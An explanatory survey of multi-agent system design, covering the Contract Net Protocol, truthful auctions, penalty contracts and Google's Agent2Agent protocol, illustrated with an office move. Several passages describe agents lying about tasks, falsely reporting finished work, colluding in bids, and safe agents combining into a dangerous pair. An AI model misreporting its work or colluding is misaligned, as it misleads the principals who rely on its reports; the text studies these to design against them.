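# Building compatible, safe and robust multi-agent systems: rules, negotiation, task allocation and the judging of completed work

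## What agents must be able to do to work together

An *agent* is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, and its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not they share a goal. The field is older than today's AI products. In *Consenting Agents*, a 1993 lecture, Rosenschein and Zlotkin described pocket computers from rival makers that would arrange meetings for their owners, each looking after its own owner's convenience. Most new agents run on a large language model, and they often delegate work to one another. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports that such delegation is a default feature of standard products like Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents of Anthropic and OpenAI.

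*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes closed systems, in which agents work within one framework under central control, from open ones, in which agents from different developers interact. Closed designs generally assume that the agents can trust one another. Open systems cannot assume this, which causes most of the difficulties below.

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by building a larger program around it. Instructions, usually in a *system prompt* that the developer writes in advance, set the agent's role and limits. Tools let it act, for example by reading a calendar, sending an email, running code or paying an invoice. Memory carries information from one step to the next. Part of the memory is the *context*, the text given to the model before each step, and part is in a database from which the program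 fetches older material. Ordinary software called the *harness* connects these parts in a loop, which Franco and Gershenson (2026) set out formally in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. The harness gives the model its context, the model outputs a request for a tool, the computer runs the tool, and the harness adds the result to the context. This repeats until the model stops. Messages from other agents are also added to the context as text. Since the context has a maximum length, early text may drop out of it, and Wibowo and Polyzos warn that safety instructions can be lost in this way.

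### Five jobs in one office move

Suppose a company of sixty people has to leave one building on Friday evening and be at work in another by eight on Monday. It asks a coordinating agent to organise the move. The removal firm, the network installer, the cleaning firm and the new landlord each have their own agent, and these agents come from different makers.

These agents have to follow rules. The landlord opens the goods lift to movers only after six in the evening, and the company forbids outsiders to look into its personnel files. Other rules govern the conversation between agents. A *protocol* is the agreed set of messages and the order in which agents may send them. It may, for example, allow an acceptance only after an offer. *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, a set of university lecture notes by Williams, defines a social law, which covers rules like the landlord's, as a set of constraints,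 each of which forbids a particular action in particular states of the world. A social law is useful only if agents can still get from any state they need to reach to any other. A rule that closed the lift all weekend would not be useful, even though agents could easily follow it, because it would prevent the move.

The agents also have to negotiate. The company would pay up to £4,000 for a Saturday crew, and the removal firm would accept £3,200. These figures are their *reservation prices*, the worst price each would accept. Any price in between leaves both better off, and each side does better if the other does not learn its limit. They also have to agree on terms other than price. Vokrinek (2013) defines cooperation between agents as a relationship between provider and customer under set conditions, such as service quality, price, due date and penalties, which a contract then confirms.

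Agents must also decide who does what, and when. The *worth* of a task is the value of the finished task to its principal, and it may fall with time. A working network is worth much less at noon on Monday than at eight, while the pictures can wait a month. An agent considering another task has to look at its *marginal worth*, which is how much the agent's total result rises if it takes on that task. A van that already has to cross town with room to spare can bring the server cabinet at almost no extra cost, whereas another firm would need a separate trip. The Contract Net Protocol, in which one agent announces a task and others bid for it, is a well-known way to find such a van. Sometimes two tasks conflict, as when the cleaners need the floor empty just when the movers want to fill it. An *arbiter*, which may be a person, an agent or a fixed procedure, decides between them.

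Agents can work together only if the coordinating agent can find candidates for the task. An *agent profile* is a machine-readable statement of what an agent can do and how to reach it. Matching means comparing profiles with the task's requirements. For example, moving servers on a Saturday might require a carrier that is insured to transport them and free that day. The firm that offers the service usually writes the profile, so a match shows only that a candidate claims to be suitable.

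Finally, an *evaluator*, which can be a person, agent or test, has to judge whether the work is complete. The installer's agent may count the network as finished once the cables are in the walls, while the company expects sixty desks to be online. Both interpretations can be right if the contract doesn't define what counts as finished.

Agents are *compatible* if they can exchange messages and tasks with agents that other people built, and interpret them in the same way. Shared interpretation is harder to achieve than exchange. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents which coordinate in ordinary language still have to connect words to actions in the same way. For example, one agent might take "delivered" to mean left at the kerb, and another might take it to mean brought to the desk. A system is *safe* if it causes no harm to principals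 or outsiders, including harm that no single agent would cause alone. It is *robust* if it still works acceptably when agents fail, lie, arrive late or come under attack. A system can be compatible without being robust, for example if every agent acts on every message it receives, so that one lying agent can make the whole system fail.

### When agents have a reason to lie

The difficulty of the five jobs depends mostly on who owns the agents. Williams distinguishes benevolent agents from self-interested ones. If one owner has the whole system, the owner can design each agent to help whenever another asks, which greatly simplifies the design. Hammond and colleagues add the condition that the agents need identical preferences over outcomes, not merely symmetrical ones. Two agents that each want the only parking bay by the door have symmetrical preferences but are rivals, while two that both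 want the whole move to finish by Monday are a team. Within a team, one agent can announce its plan and the others can fit theirs around it, because it gains nothing by lying and they gain nothing by deviating. A teammate has no reason to slant its reports, but they may still be wrong because language models make mistakes.

Agents with different principals come without that assurance. Rosenschein and Zlotkin argue that someone who builds all the agents can impose the behaviour that is best for the group, but when many designers build them, the most anyone can do is choose rules of interaction that give each designer a selfish reason to build an agent that behaves well. These rules, called the protocol, are like the rules of chess, and an agent's strategy is how it plays within them. Rival firms can agree on a protocol and keep their strategies private.

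In one example of bidding, a telephone collects offers from three long-distance carriers whose lowest acceptable prices are 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bid wins and the winner is paid what it bid, the 18-cent carrier has a reason to guess at its rivals' prices. If it expects nobody to go below 22, it may bid 21 and lose to the 20-cent carrier, although it could have done the work for less. If the lowest bid wins but the winner is paid the second-lowest bid, the 18-cent carrier collects 20 by bidding its true price. A higher bid could not raise that payment and might lose the call. A bid below 18 would change the result only if a rival had also bid below 18, and the 18-cent carrier would then win the call at a loss.

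A procedure like this, in which telling the truth is each agent's best strategy, is *incentive-compatible*. The drawback is that the customer pays 20 cents when 18 would have covered the carrier's cost. The rule also works only when carriers act alone. If the 20-cent carrier agreed to bid 30, the 18-cent carrier would collect 23 and could share the gain. That would be *collusion*, coordination between agents that benefits them or their principals at the expense of others or against the rules.

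Negotiation is harder to protect, because agents can misstate their tasks as well as the effort those tasks take. Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine two postmen who may exchange letters before setting out on a circular route eight units long. Each would have to walk all eight units to deliver his own letters. If both tell the truth, they toss a coin to decide who delivers all the letters, and each walks four units on average. If one postman hides a letter for an address one unit away, his declared round is only six units long. He cannot reasonably agree to walk eight, so the only deal left is for the other postman to deliver all the declared letters. The first postman then delivers the hidden letter himself, walking two units instead of an average of four.

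Hiding a letter is no longer profitable if the postmen can agree to toss a weighted coin, which gives the dishonest postman the whole declared round with probability *p*. The protocol picks the *p* that maximises the product of their declared savings. His declared saving is 6 − 8*p* and his colleague's is 8*p*, so the product peaks at *p* = 3/8. He therefore walks eight units with probability 3/8, and otherwise still walks two to deliver the hidden letter. He walks 4.25 units on average, compared with 4 if he is honest.

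Invented letters need a different remedy. A postman who claims a distant letter that does not exist may have to hand it over if the coin toss assigns the deliveries to the other postman, so a large enough penalty deters him. It does not deter a postman who can write a fake letter on the spot. Rosenschein and Zlotkin prove that weighted all-or-nothing deals make every such lie pointless in *concave* settings, where an extra batch of tasks never adds more work to a large load than to a smaller load within it. Their postmen's deliveries do not generally meet that condition. An office move is even further from meeting it, because its outcomes have degrees of worth and one firm's work gets in another's way. They found lying harder to prevent in such settings.

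Reports of finished work raise the same problem. A teammate can treat "the network is up" as information, but a firm that collects its fee on completion has a reason to say it even if it is false, so the company's agent needs a way to check that doesn't depend on the firm. A photograph of the cabinet is weak evidence if the installer's agent can produce one without effort, like the scribbled letter. A test connection from each of the sixty desks is stronger evidence. Checks take time and money, so a sensible contract probably reserves them for work where the fee or the possible damage is large, and relies on penalties elsewhere.

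### Why well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group

Honest agents can still undo each other's work when their instructions conflict. Suppose the landlord's agent must keep the corridors clear as fire exits, and the removal firm's agent must have every crate on the fourth floor by morning. The movers stack the crates in the fourth-floor corridor. The landlord's agent sends porters to take them down to the loading bay, and the removal firm's agent sends them up again. Each agent obeys its instructions, and each can truthfully report success several times in one night. An experiment with three agents on one shared server recreates this kind of conflict in software.

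*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classes agents working at cross-purposes as a *multi-agent risk*, a hazard that emerges from interaction, may be entirely absent when the agents run alone, and cannot be predicted by testing single agents. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal, conflict is failure among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation when agents should compete.

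A small driving simulation tested miscoordination between two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model. One was trained on American conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 scenes, although each model was following the convention it had learned. Copies without this training failed in 2. The training created the conflict, so these figures don't show how often it would happen on a real road.

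Agents can conflict even when they share conventions. An agent is *aligned* if it does what its principal wants, so if a landlord and a tenant disagree over the lift, their agents will too, even if both are perfectly aligned. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes a gap between local alignment and systemic safety, in which compliance by every component does not guarantee control of the network.

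Franco and Gershenson use two tiny agents to prove that agents can be safe alone but dangerous together. The sender only passes a number to the receiver, which runs a dangerous program if a particular number arrives and otherwise does nothing. Alone, each is safe on every input, since the sender never runs anything and the receiver never gets its number. Together they are dangerous whenever the numbers match. No list of approved agents can admit every harmless pair and exclude every harmful one. A sender of 1 is harmless with a receiver that waits for 2, so both belong on the list. A sender of 2 and a receiver that waits for 1 belong on it for the same reason. But the list then also admits the sender of 1 with the receiver that waits for 1, which is a dangerous pair. The proof shows that such pairs are possible but doesn't estimate how common they are among the agents that people actually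 use.

The problem matters in practice because agents often split tasks, and *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* points out that none of them then holds the full context. The landlord's agent has no record of why the crates are in the corridor, and the removal agent never received the fire rule. Testing either agent more thoroughly would not give it the information it lacks.

Nine cases illustrate the five jobs, each chosen because it documents a mechanism, a trial or a failure relevant to at least one of them. Two cases concern rules: a simulated market and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which agents coordinated without anyone planning it. Anthropic's Project Deal covers negotiation. The Contract Net Protocol and the three agents on one server cover allocation, while the Agent2Agent protocol and Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace cover matching. A body of recorded agent runs covers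 completion. The Scaling Trust programme of ARIA, a British research funding agency, covers all five jobs.

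## How the Contract Net Protocol allocates tasks by worth and time

In the Contract Net Protocol, one agent announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the announcing agent chooses a winner. Smith (1980) proposed it in *The Contract Net Protocol* for networks of computers that had to solve a problem together without a central controller. He tried it in a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. Later researchers kept these steps and worked on what Smith had left to the user, mainly how to calculate a bid and what to do when a contract goes wrong.

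### From announcement to report

The agent that hands out a task is its *manager*, and the agent that carries it out is its *contractor*. The roles apply to one task at a time, so an agent can be the manager of one task and the contractor for another.

The manager first broadcasts an announcement with four parts: a short description of the task, the conditions an agent must meet to bid, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline for bids. In Smith's sensor network, some computers had plenty of processing power but no sensors, so they announced that they needed signal data. Only agents with a sensor in the manager's area could bid, and each bid had to include the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors.

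Agents ignore announcements of tasks they are not eligible for and rank the others. An idle agent then bids on the task it ranks highest. The sensors preferred the nearest manager, to avoid communication problems, and waited to bid until just before that manager's deadline in case a closer one appeared. The managers wanted contractors spread across the area with a mixture of sensor types. Smith called this mutual selection, because each side chooses by its own criteria.

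A manager can award the contract as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives. If the deadline passes without one, the manager can take the best bid it has, wait, or announce the task again. The award message gives the contractor the details it needs to start work, which are left out of the announcement to keep it short. The contractor does the task and sends a final report. It can also send interim reports if the manager wants results one at a time. The manager can cancel the contract with a termination message, which also ends any subcontracts.

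Subcontracting repeats the same cycle. A contractor that divides its task into parts announces them and becomes their manager. If one part depends on another, the contractor waits until the earlier part is complete before announcing the later one. In the office move, the network installer's agent could announce the cabling first, and the desk tests only after receiving a report that the cables were in place.

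When no agent bids on a task, the manager cannot tell whether the agents are busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks, so Smith let the manager ask for an immediate reply that gives the reason. The manager can then wait for busy agents or loosen conditions that no agent meets. When most agents are busy, task announcements mainly waste messages. An idle agent can instead announce that it is available, and a manager with a suitable task can award the task to it directly.

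### What the 1980 protocol leaves open

Smith specified the message types but left much of their content to system builders. The protocol has no formula for a bid. By default, his test system gave the task to the bidder that needed the least extra information, and an idle agent choosing among several types of task bid on the one announced most recently. Neither default depended on a task's worth. Smith considered giving each task a priority number but thought this insufficient in general, because agents may disagree about which tasks matter and importance may have more than one dimension.

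The protocol also does little to account for when the work will finish. The deadline in an announcement is for submitting bids. An agent may have several binding bids outstanding, and if more than one succeeds, it does the tasks in the order the awards arrived. Smith acknowledged that an urgent task could have to wait behind less important ones.

Smith's agents cooperate, so the protocol also has no defence against a contractor that exaggerates its abilities. By default, the manager files the contractor's report without checking it, but agents with different owners need some way to check such reports. They also need a common language for their messages, which the Agent2Agent protocol is meant to provide.

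In Smith's design, a manager can detect that its contractor has failed and announce the task again, and agents keep records of recently completed contracts in case a manager fails. But Smith did not say how long a manager should wait before it treats silence as failure.

### Two tasks that lose worth while they wait

An example shows why the missing bid formula matters. Task 1 is worth 10 at the start and loses 1 an hour. Task 2 is worth 9 at the start and loses 2 an hour. Neither task's worth can fall below zero. Agent A needs two hours for either task, while agent B needs three hours for task 1 and four for task 2. Each agent does one task at a time, and a task earns its worth when finished.

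| Agent | Task 1 only | Task 2 only | Both, task 1 first | Both, task 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

If A works alone and starts with the more valuable task, it finishes task 1 after two hours for 8 and task 2 after four hours for 1, a total of 9. If it starts with the more urgent task, it earns 5 for task 2 and 6 for task 1, a total of 11. The second order earns more because a two-hour delay reduces the worth of task 2 by four units but that of task 1 by only two. When tasks take different lengths of time, the agent should start with the one with the highest ratio of loss rate to duration, as long as no task's worth reaches zero.

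Suppose a manager auctions the tasks one at a time, and each agent bids its marginal worth. For task 1, A bids 8 and B bids 7, so A wins. For task 2, A bids 3, because its total would rise from 8 to 11, and B bids 1. A therefore wins both tasks and the group earns 11. The best allocation gives task 1 to B for 7 and task 2 to A for 5, a total of 12.

The agents bid honestly and the manager chose the highest bid each time, but the result was not the best possible. Nobody had considered how giving task 1 to A would affect task 2, which only A can do quickly. If the manager had auctioned task 2 first, A would have won it with 5 against 1. A would then have bid only 6 for task 1, and B would have won it with 7. The result depends on the order of the auctions, and with many tasks a manager cannot try every order.

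### Bidding the marginal cost and reselling tasks

The agents can also correct the allocation after the auction. A holds both tasks and would lose 6 by giving up task 1, since its total would fall from 11 to 5. B would gain 7 by taking it. If B pays A 6.50 for the task, each gains 0.50 and the group's total rises to 12.

Sandholm (1993) built such trades into a system called TRACONET, in which the delivery centres of different companies exchanged deliveries. Each centre first planned its own routes and then looked for deliveries that another centre could make more cheaply. Because the centres paid each other, rivals as well as partners could take part.

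The centres based their bids on marginal cost, a calculation that Smith had left undefined. In *Contract Net Task Allocation*, Vidal writes the marginal cost of adding a task *t* to an existing set *T* as *c*(*T* + *t*) − *c*(*T*), where *c* is the agent's total cost. A centre that wanted to pass on a delivery announced the most it would pay, which was its estimated saving. Another centre bid if it could add the delivery to its routes for less. The first centre then paid the lowest bidder if the bid was still below its own saving. The winner could later pass the delivery on in the same way.

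A bid is harder to calculate while the agent's other bids are unanswered. In the two-task example, task 1 adds 8 to A's total if A does not get task 2, but only 6 if it does. If A bids for both tasks at once as though each were its only task, it bids 8 and 5. It would win both and earn 11, so a rule that charged it the full 13 it bid would leave it with a loss of 2. A bid of 6 for task 1 is safe but gives up the chance to win it against B. TRACONET's agents assumed that none of their unanswered bids would succeed, which made the calculation faster but, as Sandholm acknowledged, sometimes led to unprofitable contracts.

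TRACONET also notified losing bidders. Smith had avoided these messages to reduce traffic, but they let an agent stop reserving capacity for work it would not get. Before each bid, the agents checked that they could still do all their work if all their pending bids succeeded. The check took longer with each unanswered bid, and some agents received announcements faster than they could process them. Sandholm solved this by making them ignore older announcements, which probably would not have led to contracts.

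Trading one task at a time can miss good deals. Suppose a van has two deliveries in the same distant street. Giving one away saves almost nothing, because the van still has to drive there, but giving both away saves the whole trip. TRACONET could therefore offer groups of deliveries as a single item.

Selling tasks in groups does not always lead to the best allocation. Suppose two agents can do only one task each, and each holds a task worth 4 to itself and 6 to the other. Neither can take the other's task without dropping its own, so a one-way sale does not help, but a swap raises their combined value from 8 to 12. If agents can combine group sales, swaps and deals among several parties, a series of profitable trades will eventually reach the best allocation. With many tasks, though, this can take too many trades to be practical.

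### Building bundles without a manager

In 2009 Choi, Brunet and How published the *consensus-based bundle algorithm*, which allocates several tasks without an auctioneer. The agents alternate between two phases.

In the first phase, each agent builds a bundle of tasks. It looks for the task that would add most to its total, among those for which it can beat the highest bid it knows of. It puts this task in the best place in its schedule and repeats the search until no task qualifies or the bundle is full.

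In the second phase, agents tell their neighbours in the network which bids they think are winning and who made them. If an agent finds that another has outbid it on a task, it drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated the later bids assuming it would keep the earlier task. It then rebuilds its bundle. The process ends when all the agents have the same list of winners.

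In the two-task example, A first adds task 1 with a bid of 8, then adds task 2 with a bid of 3 and schedules it before task 1. B bids 7 for task 1 and leaves out task 2, which would add nothing. After the agents exchange bids, B drops task 1. It could now bid 1 for task 2, but this does not beat A's 3. A keeps both tasks and the group earns 11, the same as in the manager's auction.

The algorithm guarantees at least half the worth of the best possible allocation. It achieves 11/12 here, but in other cases it can fall close to half. Suppose A can take only one task and would earn 11 from task 1 or 10 from task 2, while B would earn 10 from task 1 and nothing from task 2. A takes task 1 and B has nothing useful to do, so the group earns 11 instead of 20. If A earned only slightly more than 10 from task 1, the group would earn barely more than half the optimum.

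The guarantee requires *diminishing marginal gain*, meaning that a task never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one within it. This holds in the two-task example, where each task adds less once the agent has the other. It fails for the two deliveries in one street, because the second adds more for an agent already making the first. The agents also need consistent and accurate information about what each task would earn them, and a connected network so that every bid can reach every agent, directly or through others. If the agents exchange messages in synchronized rounds, the number of rounds they need to agree is at most the number of assigned tasks multiplied by the number of links between the two most distant agents.

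The algorithm makes agents agree on who bid highest, but it doesn't give them a reason to bid honestly. An agent that wants a task can overstate its marginal worth, and the others will accept the claim.

### Making a truthful bid pay

The second-price rule gives agents a reason to bid honestly for a single task, as it did for the telephone carriers. If A and B pay for the right to do a task and keep whatever it earns, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With only task 1 for sale, A bids 8, which is what the task is worth to it, and pays B's bid of 7.

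An honest bid may no longer be an agent's best bid when a second auction follows. If A bids 8 for task 1, it wins and pays 7. It then wins task 2 with a bid of 3 and pays B's bid of 1. A earns 11 from the work and pays 8, so its profit is 3. If A bids 6 for task 1 instead, B wins it. B now has no use for task 2, so A gets that task for nothing and makes a profit of 5. A's best bid for the first task depends on what it expects in the next auction, and B faces the same problem. With many tasks, each agent has to guess the others' future bids, which depend on similar guesses.

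The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism makes honesty worthwhile again by selling all the tasks in a single auction. Each agent states how much each possible bundle of tasks is worth to it. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated worth and charges each agent for the loss it causes the others by taking part. In the example, A reports 8 for task 1, 5 for task 2 and 11 for both, while B reports 7, 1 and 7. The auctioneer gives task 2 to A and task 1 to B. A pays nothing, since B would earn 7 with or without A. B pays 6, because A would earn 11 without B but earns only 5 with it. A's profit is therefore 5 and B's is 1.

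Each agent's profit equals the group's total minus an amount that its own bid cannot change. A's profit is 12 − 7, and B's is 12 − 11. By lying, an agent can only lead the auctioneer to a worse total and so reduce its own profit. Like the second-price rule, the mechanism does not prevent collusion.

The main difficulty is the amount of calculation. With twenty tasks there are 1,048,575 possible bundles, and an agent may have to plan a whole schedule to value one of them. The auctioneer then has to find the best combination, and no known method does this quickly in every case. An approximate answer may not be good enough, because honesty is the best strategy only if the auctioneer maximises the total. The delivery centres in TRACONET could not calculate their own best routes exactly, so they would have struggled to provide the exact values the mechanism needs.

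A truthful bid can also be wrong. An agent may expect to finish a task in one hour when it needs three, and no payment rule makes the agent better at estimating. This matters for agents built on language models, whose only estimate of their own speed and chance of success may be another piece of generated text.

### Contracts that an agent can leave

Even a good estimate can become outdated if a machine breaks down or a better job appears. Smith's protocol let the manager cancel a contract without compensation, which was acceptable because the contractor had no interests of its own. An agent with its own principal would object to losing work it had already started.

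Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, proposed that each side be free to leave the contract by paying a penalty agreed at the start. The party that leaves doesn't have to prove its reasons. The parties could instead list in advance what should happen in each future case, but they may not foresee every case, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Some events are also visible to only one side, which may lie about them.

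Suppose the removal firm in the office move agrees to work on Saturday for £3,600. Its reservation price is £3,200 and the company's is £4,000, so each gains £400. The contract lets the firm withdraw if it pays a £600 penalty. Another customer then offers the firm a job on the same day, from which it would gain £1,600. If the firm pays the penalty and takes that job, it gains £1,000 instead of £400. The company loses its £400 gain but receives £600, so it is better off too, even if it finds no other crew. A penalty of £300 would have left the company worse off.

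Two agents may stay in a contract that neither wants. Whichever leaves first must pay the other a penalty, so each has a reason to wait. Sandholm and Lesser proved that contracts with penalties can still raise both sides' expected profit, and can make possible some deals that neither side would accept as fully binding contracts. Their main model has two agents that care only about average profit and know how likely various outside offers are. Agents in an open market would rarely know this, though the paper also examines what happens when their beliefs are wrong.

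Letting agents leave a contract by paying a penalty can also reduce how much they have to calculate. An agent can bid using a rough estimate, work out the details only if it wins, and leave if the contract turns out to be bad. In TRACONET, by contrast, each agent had to check before bidding that it could honour all its pending bids.

Sometimes an agent can keep its earlier commitment by passing on the new task. Ortiz, Hsu and colleagues, in *Incremental Negotiation and Coalition Formation for Resource-bounded Agents*, tested this in a simulated network of 16 sensors that tracked a moving target. Four sensors had other commitments that conflicted with any tracking work. The network dropped 2 commitments when these sensors could hold their own auctions to pass the work to neighbours, and 24 when they could not. The extra auctions raised the number of auction messages from 166 to 198. The average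 tracking error also rose, from 1.88 feet to 2.41, because the replacement sensors were further from the target. The results were preliminary, and because the sensors were cooperative, the test did not show whether a self-interested agent would describe its commitments honestly.

### When agents disappear or finish late

Losing the manager is a different problem, because all the bids go to it. In *Negotiation Protocol Comparison for Task Allocation in Highly Dynamic Environments*, Noack, Marsh and Shekh (2015) measured the effect in a military simulation where one team of agents had to destroy a set of targets. They compared the Contract Net with a distributed version in which every agent sends its bid to all the others. Each agent then calculates the same ranking, so the group can choose a contractor even if the manager is gone.

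With no losses and equal numbers of agents and tasks, both versions completed about 99.97% of the tasks. When the simulation always destroyed the manager after its announcement, the Contract Net completed none, because no other agent could make the award. The distributed version completed 90.7%. A hybrid, which began with the Contract Net and switched to the distributed version when agents stopped answering, completed 87.3%.

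The distributed version needed far more messages than the others. With 100 agents, 100 tasks and no losses, it sent 997,790 messages, compared with 19,592 for the Contract Net and 30,108 for the hybrid. That is about 10,000 messages per task, compared with about 200 for the Contract Net, because every agent has to contact every other agent about each task. The simulation assumed that agents were honest and messages always arrived, which helps the distributed version in particular. If some bids were lost or false, agents might calculate different rankings, and two of them might start the same task.

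No version completed a task after the simulation had destroyed its contractor. The tested versions did not announce a task again once they had assigned it, so this result doesn't show that auctions cannot recover from such a loss. Noack and colleagues suggest a time limit after which the manager holds a new auction, or separate agents that monitor for failures.

A new auction may come too late if the task loses worth quickly. Suppose A fails at the start of task 2 and the manager waits two hours for its report. An idle agent as fast as A could then finish the task after four hours, when it is worth 1 instead of 5. If the manager shortens the wait, it may replace a contractor that is merely slow and pay for the same work twice. Interim reports let the manager notice a problem before the work is due.

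A contractor can also miss its deadline without failing. Calvaresi, Albanese and colleagues observe in *Timing Reliability for Local Schedulers in Multi-Agent Systems* that researchers studying allocation usually assume an agent will carry out its tasks as agreed. Whether it does so on time depends on its *scheduler*, the part of the program that decides which task to run next. Common platforms for building agents use simple schedulers that ignore deadlines. Some run tasks in order of arrival, and others give each task a short turn.

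The researchers simulated groups of three, five and ten agents that used the Contract Net to hand out repeating tasks. They chose workloads that a suitable scheduler could complete on time. In one run with ten heavily loaded agents and a mix of small and large tasks, agents that handled tasks in order of arrival missed 26% of their deadlines, and agents that took turns missed 28%. With light loads and small tasks, both kinds of agent met every deadline.

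One agent in the simulation had two tasks that each took 10 seconds. The first recurred every 17 seconds and the second every 50, so together they used about 79% of its time. If the agent works in order of arrival and the second task starts just before the first becomes ready, the first waits almost 10 seconds. It then finishes almost 20 seconds after it became ready, about three seconds late. An *earliest-deadline-first* scheduler avoids this by interrupting the second task to run the first, which is due sooner.

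For independent repeating tasks that the scheduler can interrupt, this method meets every deadline as long as the tasks need no more than 100% of the agent's time. To calculate this load, the agent divides each task's running time by the interval at which it recurs and adds up the results. If an agent's load is 50%, a two-second task that recurs every 20 seconds would raise it to 60%, so the agent can safely bid. The calculation should include tasks the agent has already bid on, because it may win them all.

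Calvaresi and colleagues note that this method does not by itself cover one-off tasks or tasks that run longer than declared. They recommend reserving a fixed share of the agent's time for such tasks, so that an overrun does not delay everything else. A guarantee for the whole group also requires a limit on how long messages take to arrive. Agents built on language models have no known maximum running time unless the harness cuts them off, and an agent cut off at its time limit may not have finished the task.

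## The Agent2Agent protocol as a common language for agents

Agents can use the Contract Net only if they can read each other's messages. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in 2025, is a shared standard for agents from different makers. With A2A, an agent can find another agent, give it a task and track the task until it ends. An earlier standard also tried to define what agents mean by their messages, but this proved hard to check.

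### An earlier language based on beliefs

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, published a language with 22 types of message. Several match the steps of the Contract Net. A manager sends a *call for proposals*, and contractors answer with *propose* or *refuse*. The manager then sends *accept-proposal* or *reject-proposal*. When the work ends, the contractor sends *inform* to report the result or *failure* to explain what went wrong. The sender of a message can also specify the vocabulary it uses and a deadline for the reply.

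The message type shows what the sender is trying to do. "£500 for Saturday" could be an offer, a question or a report of what someone else paid, but a program that receives it as a *propose* message can treat it as an offer.

FIPA also specified a directory where agents could register their services and search for others. It warned that the directory could not guarantee the accuracy of its entries.

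Critics objected mainly that FIPA defined the language's messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions. An agent may send *inform* only if it believes the statement and wants the receiver to believe it too. A carrier's agent breaks this rule if it reports a delivery while believing the goods are still in the van. But outsiders see only the message, so they cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake. Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages*, argued that meaning should depend on public commitments instead. An agent that promised delivery by noon would be committed to it whatever it believed, and anyone could check at noon whether it had kept the promise.

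### How one agent finds and instructs another

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools, and the protocol does not refer to beliefs. The agent that requests a task is the *client*, and the agent that does it is the *remote agent*. A2A connects agents to each other, and each agent may also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, to reach its own tools and data.

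The remote agent's profile is called an *Agent Card*. According to Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, its main fields give the agent's name, description and provider, the addresses where it accepts messages, the optional features it supports and the ways a client can prove its identity. The card also lists the agent's skills, each with an identifier, a description, tags, example requests and the formats it accepts and produces.

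A client that knows the provider's website can find the card at a standard location there. Otherwise, it can search a catalogue, or a developer can enter the card's details by hand. A2A does not define a standard way to search catalogues, so a company that knows no suitable carriers must find or build a catalogue.

Once the client has the card, it sends a *message* containing text, files or structured data. The remote agent can answer a simple question with a single message. For longer work, it opens a *task*, which has an identifier and a state, and returns the results as *artifacts*, such as documents or images. Related messages and tasks can share a context identifier. A task can be in one of eight states, and Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists a ninth for tasks whose state is unknown.

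| State | Meaning | What the client can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | Wait or ask to cancel |
| Working | The remote agent is processing the task | Wait or ask to cancel |
| Input required | The remote agent needs more information | Answer or ask to cancel |
| Auth required | The remote agent needs a credential or approval | Provide it, refuse or negotiate |
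| Completed | The remote agent reports success | Start a new task |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | Start a new task |
| Canceled | The task ended early after a cancellation | Start a new task |
| Rejected | The remote agent declined the task | Start a new task |

The last four states are final. A client that sends another message to a finished task, or tries to cancel it, receives a specific error (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

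### One task from offer to delivery

Suppose the coordinating agent in the office move is looking for a carrier to move the server cabinet on Saturday, and finds an Agent Card that offers insured server transport. The protocol specifies where the card states this, but it does not check that the insurance exists or define what it covers. Google Cloud's developer reference *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". The client agent therefore needs its own way to match skills to the task. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace tests how well agents choose between suppliers.

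The coordinating agent asks for a price, and the carrier's agent replies with £500. A2A labels each message only as coming from the client or the remote agent. It has no equivalent of FIPA's *propose* and *accept-proposal*, so the message itself must make clear whether £500 is a binding offer, and the agents must agree on any penalty for withdrawing. A2A doesn't provide a method for negotiating, so the agents may bargain in ordinary language, as in Anthropic's Project Deal.

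Developers can add such features through *extensions*. For example, a group of carriers could agree on a standard format for binding offers and require it on their cards. The carriers would then share a common format, but only with clients that had also adopted it. The documentation of A2A's Go library on pkg.go.dev lists an error for clients that do not declare support for a required extension.

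The coordinating agent accepts the price, and the carrier's agent opens a task in the *submitted* state. This state confirms that the carrier's agent has received the task but doesn't indicate when it will start. A2A has no standard field for a task's priority or deadline, so the carrier may serve another customer first. The same problem arises within a single company. TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards* gives the example of a salesperson's update to a customer record, which can trigger work for agents in several departments. The company has to decide which agent goes first, because the protocol has no mechanism for deciding this.

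When the carrier starts work, its agent changes the state to *working*. The client can ask for the status at intervals, keep a connection open for live updates, or give an address where the remote agent can send notifications. Live updates and notifications are available only if the card lists them. The remote agent must try to deliver each notification at least once, so the same one may arrive twice. A2A does not limit how long a task can stay in the *working* state, so the client has to decide how long to wait without an update before treating the task as failed, as in Smith's protocol.

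The carrier's agent then needs the cabinet's weight, so it changes the task's state to *input required*. The client replies using the task's identifier, and work resumes. If the client gives the wrong weight, the protocol cannot detect the error.

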